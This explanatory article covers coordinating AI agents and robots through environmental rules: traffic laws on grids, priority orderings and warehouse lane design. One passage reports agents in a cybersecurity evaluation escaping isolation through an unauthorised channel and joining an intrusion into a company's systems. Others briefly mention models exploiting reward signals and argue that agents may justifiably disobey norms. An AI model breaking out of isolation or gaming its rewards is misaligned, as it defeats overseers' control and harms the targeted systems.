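# Coordinating many AI agents through rules in their shared environment

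## Rules in the environment and alignment of the agent

AI agents are programs and robots that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. More and more of them share roads, warehouse floors, code repositories, markets and servers, where they can block one another or crowd a resource until it stops working. Designers can address these problems in the agents or in their environment. Agent-level alignment makes each agent behave well through its training, instructions or built-in goals. An environment-level rule is part of the shared setting and fixes who may act, where or when, regardless of which agents are present.

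Agents can each behave well and still fail to coordinate. Suppose two delivery robots running the same software meet from opposite directions at a passage wide enough for only one. If the software makes a robot wait whenever another wants the passage, both wait and neither gets through. If it makes them go, they meet in the middle. Making the robots more considerate would not solve the problem. Game theorists call this an anti-coordination problem, a situation in which agents do well only if they choose differently from one another. Two copies of one program, facing mirror images of the same scene, have no reason to choose differently.

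Bystanders have filmed driverless cars in much this position. DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street*, an undated post on a small British taxi-trade blog, describes a clip of two Waymo robotaxis facing each other in a street wide enough for one, each repeatedly trying to edge past. A better-documented pair sat motionless at a junction in Miami Beach until one turned right, according to Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection*. Neither account establishes what the software was doing, so the cause is unclear. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) cite a third Waymo video, from July 2024, and treat the problem as one of tie-breaking. They also tested language models on a simulated narrow tunnel, an experiment covered in the later section on such models.

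Cars from different makers get stuck too. In Austin in October 2026, a Waymo met a Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi, on a street lined with parked cars. According to World Journal's *誰會讓路？*, the Zoox gave way by backing up until a parked car blocked it, but this was not enough. The Waymo kept creeping towards it, although by then there was room to pass.

### The arithmetic of going first

An obvious fix inside the agent is a coin toss. If each robot independently goes with probability p on each turn, exactly one goes with probability 2p(1−p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals one half. The robots then need two turns on average, and about 3% of encounters are still unsettled after five. Robots that strongly favor going or waiting do worse. At p = 0.1, where each robot usually yields, exactly one goes on 18% of turns and both wait on 81%. At p = 0.9, exactly one still goes on 18% of turns,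 but both drive in on 81%.

A sign reading "eastbound first" settles which of two robots goes first, on the first turn and every time, provided that both follow it. This is a priority ordering, a rule that determines which of several competing agents goes first. A give-way sign at a side road is an everyday example. Factories also use priority orderings. *A traffic management system for large and heterogeneous vehicles* (2026) describes a system in which each automated vehicle requests the next segments of its path and proceeds only if no other vehicle has reserved them. In narrow corridors, hand-written rules on right of way and direction of travel can override that first-come order. Conflicts are best caught before vehicles enter a corridor, because vehicles that deadlock inside one must stop, wait for the system to process the conflict and manoeuvre back out before they can resume their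 tasks.

Flipping a coin to decide whether to act works less well with more agents. Suppose ten agents share a server that can handle one request in each short time slot. If each agent independently tries with probability p, exactly one tries with probability 10p(1−p)⁹. Even with the best choice, p = 1/10, only 39% of slots have a single user. Nobody tries in 35% of slots, and in the remaining 26% there is overload, which means that more agents use a resource at once than it can serve. A timing schedule, a rule that assigns agents different times to act, avoids this by giving each of the ten its own slot in turn. If all ten have work, every slot has exactly one user.

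A rota wastes slots on agents that have nothing to do. If only one of the ten agents is active, nine out of ten slots go unused, and that agent waits an average of four and a half slots for its turn. The table compares the rota with two kinds of coin-tossing agent. The first kind knows how many others are active and adjusts its odds to match, while the second always tries with probability 1/10.

| Active agents | Slots used well under the rota | Coin toss, number active known | Coin toss, always 1/10 |
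|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 42% | 29% |
| 5 | 50% | 41% | 33% |
| 10 | 100% | 39% | 39% |

Agents that know how many are active beat the rota when that number is four or fewer, and lose to it when the number is five or more. Agents without that knowledge never do better than the rota. But knowing the number is itself a form of coordination, and something has to supply it.

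A priority ordering avoids the rota's empty slots because the highest-ranked agent with work takes the next one. But somebody has to know who is waiting, and an agent at the bottom of the ranking may wait indefinitely if those above it always have work. A reserved lane sets aside part of the shared space or capacity for one direction, class or holder, as a bus lane does. Like a rota, it can leave capacity unused, since a bus lane is empty between buses while the cars next to it queue.

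### Posted rules, enforced rules and the agents that meet them

The sign at the passage is a posted rule. Agents can read it and the designers ask them to follow it, but nothing stops them from breaking it. With an enforced rule, the environment itself prevents a forbidden action from taking effect. Examples are a barrier that stays down until the passage is clear and a file lock that rejects a second editor's changes. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between norms, which an agent can violate at the risk of a sanction, and physical constraints, which it cannot violate. Traffic lights are norms, since a red light does not physically stop anyone.

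A count of broken rules can therefore mislead. The count can be zero when every agent respects a posted rule, but also when every agent tries to break an enforced rule and fails. For this reason, *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) records attempted and realised violations separately. A later section discusses its tests.

How much enforcement a rule needs depends on the agents that encounter it. A simple agent follows a fixed procedure and does not model other agents. For a fleet of simple robots, a sign stating the rule is enough if their procedure includes reading it. Designers of such fleets often go further and set a social law, which restricts every agent's actions in advance so that each can plan as if it were alone.

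A strategic agent picks whatever best serves its own goal, given the rule and what others do. "Eastbound first" can work even when both agents are strategic, because a westbound agent that expects the eastbound one to drive in gains nothing by driving in as well. But a driver who slips into a bus lane arrives sooner whether or not other drivers obey, so a painted line will not keep strategic drivers out without a camera or a kerb. An adaptive agent changes its behaviour with experience of the rule and of the other agents. If it finds that oncoming cars back up whenever it creeps forward, it may learn to creep, and a sign that worked at first may stop working within months. A non-compliant agent breaks the rule, whether by intent, fault or ignorance. This includes a robot that missed the sign because its camera was dirty, as well as one that saw the sign and drove on. The types overlap, and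 the same language-model agent can act strategically in a market and break a rule in a repository because it is unaware of the notice.

The game theory term "equilibrium" helps describe how well a rule works on strategic agents. It means a set of choices from which no single agent gains by changing its own. The narrow passage has two obvious equilibria, east goes while west waits and the reverse, and the sign's only function is to select one. Other equilibria are bad for the group as a whole. Suppose that ten drivers can take a short road, on which the trip lasts as many minutes as there are cars on it, or a long road that always takes ten minutes. If all ten take the short road, they are in equilibrium, because each spends ten minutes and none would save time by switching. Their travel time totals 100 minutes. If five took each road, the total would be 75 minutes, because five drivers would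 spend five minutes each and the other five would spend ten.

The price of anarchy here is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total, which is 100/75, or about 1.33. Nine drivers on the short road and one on the long is also an equilibrium, but its total is 91 minutes, so it doesn't determine the ratio. An enforced cap of five cars on the short road would reduce the total to 75 minutes, and the five drivers turned away would still take ten minutes each, as they would with everyone on the short road. Drivers who cared about the total as much as about themselves could reach the same split without a cap, though they would still have to settle which five took the long road.

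### Where the coordination should sit

The idea of coordinating agents through their environment is older than language models. In *Ledger-State Stigmergy*, Paredes García (2026) traces it partly to Weyns and colleagues, who wanted designers to treat the environment as a component in its own right rather than an inert container for agents. Omicini and colleagues added "coordination artifacts", objects in the environment that hold the rules of interaction, so that agents can work together without knowing of one another.

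Several recent papers revive the idea as a claim about AI safety. Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that aligning individual models will not suffice, because the same population of agents can produce very different outcomes under different institutions, meaning the rules that turn individual actions into collective results. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies this argument to what it calls artificial commons, which are codebases, public databases and computing power that many agents draw on. An agent does nothing wrong by using a little more of a shared server to serve its user, but a thousand agents doing the same can bring the server down. The paper reasons mainly from human commons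 and existing literature, and the group's own experiments are still under way.

*Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion among language models in simulated markets, gives another reason not to rely on the agent's own alignment. An instruction in a prompt does not bind a model as an institution does, and the paper cites evidence that capable systems carry the wrong goal into new situations or exploit the signals meant to reward good behaviour.

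The opposing view starts from the fact that rule-writers cannot foresee every situation. If the eastbound robot breaks down at the mouth of the passage, the westbound robot will wait there for as long as it obeys "eastbound first", though any sensible driver would go round. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports a proof by Huang and colleagues that when contracts are incomplete, meaning that they do not cover every contingency, no mechanism can eliminate the gap between equilibrium play and the best collective outcome. Agents that give weight to the group's welfare can close this gap. However, Huang's group made its agents prosocial through a system prompt, the kind of constraint that *Institutional AI* considers too weak to rely on.

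Capable agents may also get around the rules that do exist. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) restates an older sociological finding that incentive structures erode as participants adapt to them, and that institutions either update or stop working. Törnberg concedes that his own proposals have this weakness, since a journal that requires agents to review papers in order to publish may get superficial reviews and collusion. On this view, the agents themselves must be disposed to behave well, because only the agent is present when a situation arises that no one foresaw.

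Törnberg's opening example supports both camps. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up tasks. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The isolation was a rule in the environment, and it failed because the environment had a gap, but better-behaved agents would not have used that gap.

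Few of these writers want to rely on environmental rules alone or on alignment alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, makes the design of the market in which agents trade its primary layer of defence, but keeps the baseline safety of individual agents as another layer, alongside monitoring and regulation. The layers back each other up only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Cosmos Institute's *of swarms and sand gods* favours limits on what agents can do over trust in their character, but grants that such limits "don't do away with the need for aligned models". The disagreement is about how well designers can foresee the situations a rule must cover and how hard agents will try to get around it, both of which vary a good deal between a warehouse and a stock exchange.

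The line between agent and environment is also not sharp, because agents can carry a coordinating rule inside themselves. In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026), vehicles at a contested passage work out who goes first without a sign or communication. Each starts with an independently drawn bias and settles on a role during the encounter, so the symmetry that trapped the two courteous robots does not arise. The method worked for a fleet of ten, assuming that each vehicle meets at most one other at a time.

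Hayler and colleagues propose that independent developers all put the same text, a "coordination-friendly definition", into the prompts of their language model agents. One version tells an agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, including a division of roles that could just as well be reversed. They tested it on a game in which one player can either signal to the other with a lamp, for a possible 10 points, or reveal the answer, for a guaranteed 5. Without the text, models picked incompatible meanings for the lamp, and each assumed its own was the natural one. Models given the text consistently chose to reveal the answer.

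The text also made agents too cautious in games where they could have developed a convention through play. "Eastbound first" is an arbitrary convention, and "westbound first" would work just as well. An agent with this text in its prompt should therefore not assume "eastbound first" unless someone has put up the sign.

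## Traffic laws for robots on a grid

Around 1990, a Stanford project called Gofer aimed to put about 100 mobile robots in a planned university building. Members of the department would each program their own robots, much as they used their own workstations. No one could plan every route, and robots that negotiated at every encounter might spend most of their time negotiating. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) proposed traffic laws instead. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, head-on collisions cannot happen, and no robot has to negotiate or call a central controller. Shoham and Tennenholtz had published a preliminary report, *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies*, in 1992.

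Each programmer builds the law into a robot and plans assuming that the others have done the same. It is a posted rule because nothing on the floor stops a robot whose programmer left the law out.

### One loop through every cell

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed their traffic laws for m robots on a square grid of n by n cells, which could represent the aisles of a supermarket or warehouse. In each time step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. Robots collide if they are in the same cell. Targets arrive at random times, and a robot has to reach its target but need not stay there. A useful law must prevent collisions and still let the robots reach their targets, so it cannot ban all movement.

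Their crudest law works even for robots with no sensors. It sends every robot around a one-way loop through all the cells. The loop climbs the right-hand column to the top of the grid, then winds down through the other columns, going left along one row and right along the next. Every robot advances one cell per step, so the distances between them along the loop never change, and robots that start in different cells never collide.

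The law makes robots take long detours. On a 10 by 10 grid the loop has 100 cells, so a robot must travel 99 steps to reach the cell directly behind it. Without the law, the longest trip, between opposite corners, takes 18 steps. For a randomly chosen target, the average trip is 50 steps round the loop and fewer than seven by the shortest path.

Robots that can sense their neighbors could take turns, each moving only in its own time slot. Shoham and Tennenholtz rejected this because, with m robots, a trip would take roughly m times as long as it would for a robot alone. Robots could still block one another, and adding or removing one would require reprogramming the whole system, which the designers wanted to avoid.

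### One-way streets

Their better law assumes that each robot can detect others in the cells immediately around it, including diagonally. It resembles a city with one-way streets around large blocks:

1. Streets divide the grid into blocks, each 2m cells wide and 2m cells high.
2. Streets alternate in direction. Along the rows, odd-numbered streets run right and even-numbered ones left. Along the columns, odd-numbered streets run down and even-numbered ones up.
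3. The robot that arrives at a junction first goes first. In a tie, the robot travelling on a column has priority.
4. A robot may turn only a small fixed number of times before it leaves the streets and enters the block that contains its target.
5. It enters at the left end of the block's lowest row and heads for the right-hand corner. When it finds another robot directly ahead, or when it reaches the corner, it stops and waits for slightly more than 2n time steps.
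6. From that corner it takes a shortest route to the diagonally opposite corner, passing through its target on the way. It then follows a fixed path out of the block and rejoins the streets as if at a junction.

Otherwise, a robot may stop only if the one in front of it has stopped.

The diagonal crossing prevents collisions inside a block. Every step on a shortest route brings a robot exactly one cell closer to the far corner. Because robots leave the near corner at different times, they are always at different distances from the far corner and cannot be in the same cell. A robot can still reach any target in the block by choosing a shortest route that passes through that target.

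Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that this law prevents all collisions. They also proved that a robot that would need t steps to reach its target alone can reach it in t + 2n + o(n) steps under the law. The o(n) term covers delays that become negligible relative to n as the grid grows. A trip to a target n steps away takes about three times as long as it would on an empty floor. The robot is parked for most of the extra time and can switch off its engine, so on long trips it uses hardly any more energy than it would alone.

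The theorem applies to large, nearly empty grids because its proof assumes that the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of n. A grid 1,000 cells wide would have on the order of 32 robots on a million cells. A 10 by 10 grid would have about three robots, and their blocks would be six cells wide, which leaves no room for a network of streets.

Two variants relax these conditions. The long wait spares robots repeated stops, because the first move after a stop takes c times as much time and energy as an ordinary one. If c is small, say 1.5, the designer can drop the wait, and a trip takes about ct steps. Shoham and Tennenholtz concluded that robots that accelerate quickly and with little energy might be more useful than an elaborate communication scheme. For crowded floors, with any number of robots below n, they treated the whole grid as a single block. Robots cross it diagonally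 by any shortest route and return along the edges, so each reaches a target within 4n steps. On the 10 by 10 grid that is 40 steps, compared with 99 on the loop.

The table applies all four laws to a target 1,000 steps away on a grid 1,000 cells wide, ignoring the smaller delays.

| Law | Number of robots | Time to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| One loop through every cell | Below 1,000 | Up to 999,000 steps |
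| Whole grid as one block | Below 1,000 | Up to 4,000 steps |
| One-way streets | On the order of 32 | About 3,000 steps |
| One-way streets, no long wait, c = 1.5 | On the order of 32 | About 1,500 steps |

The street law also gives a robot more freedom than the loop does. A robot with several errands can choose their order, using information that neither the designer nor the other robots have. One-way lanes are also common in working warehouses, where floors are far more crowded than the theorem allows.

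### Finding a law

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these laws by hand, but they also asked whether a computer could find such laws. The designer first lists the situations that every agent must be able to move between, such as "at the loading bay" and "at shelf 12". A law is useful if each agent has a lawful plan for getting from any of these situations to any other, no matter what the other agents lawfully do.

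Finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The search is difficult because prohibitions interact. A ban on left turns may make it safe to drive straight on at one junction but block the only way through another.

The proof uses the same kind of conflict. It starts from 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle where the goal is to find values that satisfy every condition in a list. A typical condition is "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". Shoham and Tennenholtz turned each condition into a step an agent has to take. The agent can take it with the action "x" only if the law forbids the action "not x", and similarly for the other letters. Choosing which actions to forbid is then the same as solving the puzzle.

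This is less of a problem because a designer needs to find the law only once, before the robots start. A computer can also find a law in reasonable time if few actions are possible in each situation, the list of required situations has a fixed length, and short, predictable plans connect them. *On the Automatic Synthesis of Social Laws for Mobile Robots* (Benyitzhak and Tennenholtz, 1997) gives an algorithm for robots on a grid with arbitrary obstacles, provided that the floor is 2-connected, meaning that blocking any one cell would not cut it in two.

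### Chance and rewards

On Shoham and Tennenholtz's grid, each move always takes a robot to the intended place. Real robots' wheels can slip, and some trips are worth more than others. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extends social laws to settings where actions have uncertain results and agents collect rewards. An agent that accounted for everything the others might do would face an enormous planning problem, since ten robots with five options each have nearly ten million combinations of actions at every time step.

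Fernandez and colleagues instead let each agent plan in a single-agent projection, a simplified version of the environment in which all the other agents follow a fixed default, such as standing still. The agent then has only its own five options to consider. Its guaranteed utility, E, is the most it can expect to earn in this projection, with later rewards counting for less. The name is misleading because the other agents will not actually follow the default.

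A second number, α, measures the share of E that an agent keeps when the others are also acting. An environment is α-robust for an agent if the agent earns at least α·E when all agents, including this one, follow plans that are optimal in their own projections. If E is 10 and α is 0.8, the agent earns at least 8, so it may lose up to 2 by planning as if it were alone.

The smallest example has two robots on a 2 by 2 grid. The blue robot's goal is to get from the northwest cell to the southeast cell, and the red robot's goal is to make the opposite trip. Each earns 1 for arriving, but both earn nothing if they collide. Without a law, neither robot can be sure of earning anything, because the other may move into its path. If the law allows only clockwise moves, blue goes through the northeast cell, red goes through the southwest cell, and both arrive. An anticlockwise law would work equally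 well.

To calculate α, Fernandez and colleagues first solve each agent's projection and record every action that is optimal in each situation. There are often ties, because a robot that has to go east and south may do equally well in either order. They then set up one worst-case problem per agent, in which an imaginary planner controls all the agents and chooses among their recorded actions to minimize that agent's reward. The agent's robustness is its reward in this worst case divided by its E, and the environment's α is the lowest robustness of any agent.

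The imaginary planner is malicious, though real robots with equally good options could make the same choices by accident. The method needs an accurate model of the environment and at least approximate solutions for every agent. It simplifies the agents' planning more than the designer's checking, because the designer still has to track all the agents at once in each worst-case problem.

Fernandez and colleagues tried the method on two robots in grids two cells high and of varying length. Each move carries a penalty of 1 and each collision a penalty of 100, so the robots minimise penalties instead of earning rewards. When moves always succeed, robots that travel in separate lanes have an α of 1, whether they go in the same or opposite directions. Robots that swap diagonally opposite corners do much worse. Each has to change rows and can do so equally well in any column, but some combinations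 of choices cause a collision. A law that allows only clockwise movement and makes each robot change rows as late as possible raises α back to 1. When moves can fail, no scenario reaches 1.

They also tested a speed limit. A fast move costs 1 but may slip into the wrong cell, while a slow move costs 2 and always succeeds. Requiring slow moves prevents slips but doubles the basic cost of each move, so if fast moves never slip, the speed limit just adds cost. When fast moves succeeded only 60% or 80% of the time, the speed limit helped robots passing in opposite lanes and made no difference to robots travelling side by side. For robots swapping corners under the clockwise law, it helped on short grids and hurt on long ones. Without the clockwise law, it only added cost, since the robots could still choose conflicting routes.

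A strict law therefore tends to have a high α and a low E, and a loose law the reverse. Suppose a robot has an E of 10 under a loose law with an α of 0.5, so it can count on 5. A strict law with an α of 1 is better for that robot only if its E under that law is above 5. Other robots on the same floor may have different values of E and prefer the other law. Fernandez and colleagues leave the choice to the designer, and suggest that a more flexible law, such as one that has robots slow down only when another robot is near, might do better than either.

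### What a law-breaker gains

All these guarantees assume that everyone obeys. Shoham and Tennenholtz ended their paper by asking how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents. Zlotkin and Rosenschein objected in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996) that agents in these systems follow the law because their designers built them to, not because they benefit from it. If an agent can do better by breaking the law while everyone else obeys, the law is not stable. This matters most when different people build the agents, as at Stanford, because each designer may be tempted to leave the law out.

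The one-way loop shows how much a robot can gain by breaking the law. Suppose ten robots are spaced ten cells apart on the 10 by 10 grid, and one has a target four cells behind it. That robot needs 96 steps to reach the target legally, but only four if it reverses. Reversing four cells causes no collision, though it leaves the robot behind it only two cells away. If the target had been five cells back, the two would have collided on the fifth step. The law-breaker also cannot safely reverse again. All the robots move at the same speed, so the gap stays at two cells once it resumes moving forward, and reversing by even one cell would cause a collision.

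In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) accepted that a law may be irrational for agents with different designers to follow, and looked for laws that agents would have no reason to break. His agents judge each action by its worst possible result. A social law limits each of two agents to a set of permitted actions. The law is stable if, as long as the other agent obeys, all of an agent's permitted actions guarantee it the same payoff and no forbidden action guarantees it more.

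He found that a law that leaves agents some choice can be more stable than one that dictates exactly what they do. In his example, two investors choose among options A, B, C and D, and each gets a payoff of 1 if both stick to A or B. If the law requires the first investor to choose A, the second can profit by switching to D, which may lose money against B. If it requires the first to choose B, the second can profit by switching to C, which may lose money against A. If the law only forbids C and D, the second investor doesn't know whether the first will pick A or B, so neither switch is safe.

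This works only if agents are cautious. Suppose D pays 5 against A and loses 1 against B. An investor who considers A and B equally likely and cares about the average result expects to earn 2 from D, and so will break the law. Tennenholtz defends the assumption of caution for agents that have promised a client a certain result, and shows that similar results hold for agents that try to minimise regret. He also proves that some games have no stable law, and that finding one where it exists is again NP-complete.

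### How many violators a law can survive

Incentives cannot make a broken-down robot follow the rules. In *Robust Normative Systems* (2008), Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge point out that penalties also have limits, since violations may be hard to detect and punishment is hard to impose across national borders. They therefore ask how well a norm works when some agents ignore it. One of their measures, k-robustness, is based on how many agents can deviate while the norm still achieves its purpose.

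By this measure, the one-way loop is not robust to even one violator. If one of the ten evenly spaced robots breaks down, the one behind it drives into it on the tenth step, because the law does not require robots to have sensors. If nothing stops the others, all nine will have crashed within 90 steps. If the robots had sensors and were allowed to stop, they would avoid the crashes, but all nine would be standing in a queue within 81 steps. The robot that broke the law by reversing four cells did no damage, but a norm is robust to one violator only if it withstands anything that violator might do.

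It can also matter which agents disobey. Ågotnes and his co-authors describe four agents that share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent *a* needs the printer and a PC, *b* needs the printer and a scanner, *c* needs a scanner and a PC, and *d* needs only a scanner. The norm tells an agent that has everything it needs to release it all on its next turn, so that every agent can repeatedly get what it needs. If *a* ignores the norm, it can keep the printer forever and *b* never gets it. In the same way, *b* can keep the printer from *a*. If only one of *c* and *d* keeps a scanner, the other agents can share the second one, but if both do, *b* can't get a scanner.

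The norm therefore still works if the one violator is *c* or *d*, but not if it is *a* or *b*. A designer who knew only that one agent would disobey could not rely on the norm. If the designer knew which agent it was, they might be able to rely on it, or they could buy a second printer. Checking whether a given group's obedience is enough can be very hard in general, but Ågotnes and colleagues show that it is easy when the goal must hold however events unfold, as with avoiding collisions.

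Some violations are worth allowing. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that an intelligent agent should be able to disobey the norms of its environment. They distinguish justified exceptions from direct violations, civil disobedience and trolling. When a broken robot blocks the loop, for example, a queued robot that cuts through a clear neighbouring row breaks the law, but it is the only one that will reach a target on the other side.

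## One-way lanes and priorities in robot warehouses

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved their street law for a nearly empty floor. Warehouse operators run hundreds of robots through aisles one robot wide, and researchers now simulate floors with robots in more than 40% of the open cells. Robots at that density constantly block one another, so their control software combines lanes with priority orderings that change from step to step.

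One owner controls all the robots in this section, and the owner's software knows every robot's position and destination. No robot hides its destination or refuses to give way, so the results come from simple agents, not strategic ones.

Researchers call the problem multi-agent path finding. As on Shoham and Tennenholtz's grid, robots move one cell at a time and may not share a cell. Two neighbours may not swap cells either. In the lifelong version, a robot gets a new destination as soon as it reaches its current one. The usual measure of success is throughput, the average number of destinations the robots together reach per time step.

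An ideal plan would consider all the robots together, but for 100 robots the number of possible joint moves in a single step has 70 digits. Finding the best joint plan is NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as finding a useful social law. Okumura, Machida and colleagues note in *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (2019) that the best optimal planners struggle to handle a few hundred robots in a realistic time. In a working warehouse, the software also has to keep replanning as new orders arrive.

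### Planning one robot at a time

Prioritised planning replaces the joint search with a smaller search for each robot. The software ranks the robots and plans the shortest path for the first as if it were alone. Then, going down the ranking, it finds each robot the shortest path that avoids where the higher-ranked robots will be at each time step. This method is fast, but it plans each robot's path without considering the robots ranked below it.

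A small corridor shows what can go wrong. It has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east, and is closed at both ends. A bay beside cell 4 has room for one robot. Robot A has to go from cell 1 to cell 5, and robot B from cell 5 to cell 1.

If A plans first, it drives straight through and arrives at step 4. B moves to cell 4 at step 1 and into the bay at step 2. A passes the bay at step 3, and B then drives west and arrives at step 7. If B plans first, it drives straight west and reaches cell 3 at step 2, before A can get past that cell to the bay. A then has no way to let B pass, so the planner finds no solution, even though planning A first produces one.

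If the bay is beside cell 3 instead, both planning orders fail. Whichever robot plans first drives through cell 3 at step 2, when the other needs that cell to reach the bay. The robots could pass each other if the first one waited one step, but a robot that plans as if it were alone has no reason to wait.

Designers can rule out such failures with a layout that gives every robot a route avoiding all the other robots' starting points and destinations. Any priority order then works, but Okumura and colleagues point out that such a layout is hard to arrange on a crowded floor. Another remedy is to search for a good order. In *Prioritised Planning*, Morag, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked out the best solutions that prioritised planning can produce on a popular set of benchmark problems, so faster methods can be compared against them.

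### Passing priority along

Okumura and colleagues' method, priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT), plans only one step ahead and updates the ranking at every step:

1. A robot that has not reached its destination gains one point of priority. A robot that has just arrived drops to the bottom.
2. The highest-ranked robot chooses the neighbouring cell closest to its destination.
3. If a robot that has not yet chosen a move is in that cell, it inherits the higher priority and chooses next. It has to leave, and it may not swap places with the robot that is pushing it.
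4. If the pushed robot finds a free cell, or can push another robot out of the way in turn, all these moves go ahead. If it cannot, the first robot tries its next-best cell. This is the backtracking.
5. The software continues down the ranking until every robot has a move, and then all of them move at once.

Inheritance matters when a middle-ranked robot is in the way. Suppose A ranks first, C second and B third. A wants B's cell, and B can leave only through C's cell. If the robots chose strictly by rank, C would choose before B and might stay put, leaving B stuck and A waiting. With inheritance, B chooses before C and can make C move. *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) traces the idea to resource scheduling, where a low-priority task can hold something that a high-priority task needs.

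If every two neighbouring cells lie on a loop, PIBT guarantees that every robot reaches its destination within d × m steps, where m is the number of robots and d is the length of the shortest path between the two cells farthest apart. For ten robots on a 10 by 10 grid, the limit is 18 × 10 = 180 steps. The one-way loop has a lower worst case, 99 steps, but its detours are long.

The loops let the top-ranked robot move even on a full floor. When it pushes the robot in front, the push can travel round the loop until the last robot moves into the cell that the top-ranked robot has left. The top-ranked robot therefore always gets closer to its destination. It arrives within d steps and drops to the bottom of the ranking, and another robot takes its place at the top. This rotation prevents the indefinite waiting that a fixed ranking can cause.

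Any floor that stays connected when one cell is blocked satisfies the condition, and so does a one-way ring. The corridor with a bay does not, because it has no loops. Under PIBT, a robot parked at the closed end of an aisle can permanently block another robot whose destination is that end cell. The parked robot has no way out, so the other waits beside it at every step. *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem Using Priority Inheritance* (2022) observes that waiting does not help, because the order of priority between the robots never changes. It proposes temporary priorities to solve this.

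The guarantee also doesn't cover efficiency. *Anytime Single-Step MAPF Planning with Anytime PIBT* (2025) points out that the top-ranked robot takes its own best move even if this delays all the others, so the results can be arbitrarily bad. In Okumura and colleagues' tests, though, an ordinary laptop planned routes for 1,000 robots on a map of about 43,000 cells in at most five seconds, and the robots' total travel time averaged less than 1.5 times the optimum.

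PIBT depends heavily on all the robots having a single owner. A robot has to back away from its destination whenever a higher-ranked robot pushes it. If rival companies shared the floor, one could keep its robots near the top of the ranking by never reporting that they had arrived. The section on shared machines mentions payments designed for self-interested path planners.

### Lanes as prices and as prohibitions

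Planners that look only a few steps ahead can send too many robots into the same aisle. Lanes reduce this problem by giving robots a shared direction of travel before they meet. Wang and Botea used strict one-way lanes in 2008. In 2015, Cohen, Uras and Koenig proposed "highways", which robots may leave or drive along in the wrong direction. A move in a highway's direction counts as 1 and any other move counts as more, and each robot looks for the path with the lowest total instead of the shortest path.

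The weight given to a wrong-way move determines how firmly robots keep to the lanes. In the common "crisscross" layout, rows and columns alternate in direction, like the streets in Shoham and Tennenholtz's law. A robot that needs to reach the cell directly behind it can go round through the next row in three lawful moves. It therefore reverses if a wrong-way move counts as two lawful moves, but goes round if it counts as four.

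In *Guidance Graph Optimization for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) use software to choose the weights in a guidance graph. The graph assigns a weight to every move between neighbouring cells, separately for each direction, and to waiting in each cell. Higher weights discourage an action more. The software draws 100 random sets of weights, simulates the traffic under each and uses the best 50 to guide the next draw. It repeats this 100 times. The team also trained a small neural network to set the weights from simulated traffic.

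The table shows throughput for robots that PIBT controls. The last column gives the better of the two automatic methods.

| Map | Robots | No lanes | Crisscross | Optimised costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 400 | 5.22 | 6.65 | 7.64 |
| Open floor | 1,000 | 19.48 | 23.84 | 25.98 |
| Rooms joined by doorways | 1,500 | 2.51 | 2.75 | 3.13 |
| Video-game map | 1,200 | 3.05 | 4.16 | 4.98 |

In the warehouse, hand-drawn lanes raised throughput by 27% and optimised lanes raised it by 46%. A robot reached a new destination about every 77 steps without lanes and about every 52 with the optimised ones. The robots and their priority rule were the same, so the gain came entirely from the map.

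Lanes made an even bigger difference to RHCR, a planner that plans further ahead. It replans all the robots' paths every few steps and removes collisions that would occur within a short time window. With 220 robots in the same warehouse and no lanes, every simulation ended in congestion, which Zhang and colleagues defined as more than half of the robots standing still. With crisscross lanes, every simulation ran to the end with a throughput of 5.59, and optimised costs raised this to 6.58.

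Good lanes can also make up for a simpler planner. With 150 robots, PIBT had a throughput of 3.75 without lanes and 4.77 with them. RHCR without lanes did slightly better, at 4.95, but each simulation took 87 seconds of computing, compared with about 0.6 seconds for PIBT with lanes.

Badly chosen lanes can be worse than none. In a smaller warehouse with 88 robots and a third planner, setting movement costs with a hand-written formula based on earlier traffic reduced throughput from 4.34 to 4.07. Finding the optimised costs took between one and 55 hours, and Zhang and colleagues concede that they cannot explain why a particular set works. A warehouse manager who moves a shelf might have to run the search again.

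Zhang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of Edge Directions and Weights for Mixed Guidance Graphs*, asked when it is better to prohibit wrong-way travel than to penalize it. Their simulated robots are more realistic because they can only drive forwards or turn on the spot, so they take longer to get out of each other's way and head-on meetings cause longer delays. But too many prohibitions cause detours, and badly chosen ones can cut off part of the floor. Any passage that is the only link between two areas has to stay two-way. If the software finds an area that robots can leave but not enter, it reverses some of the lanes leading out and checks again.

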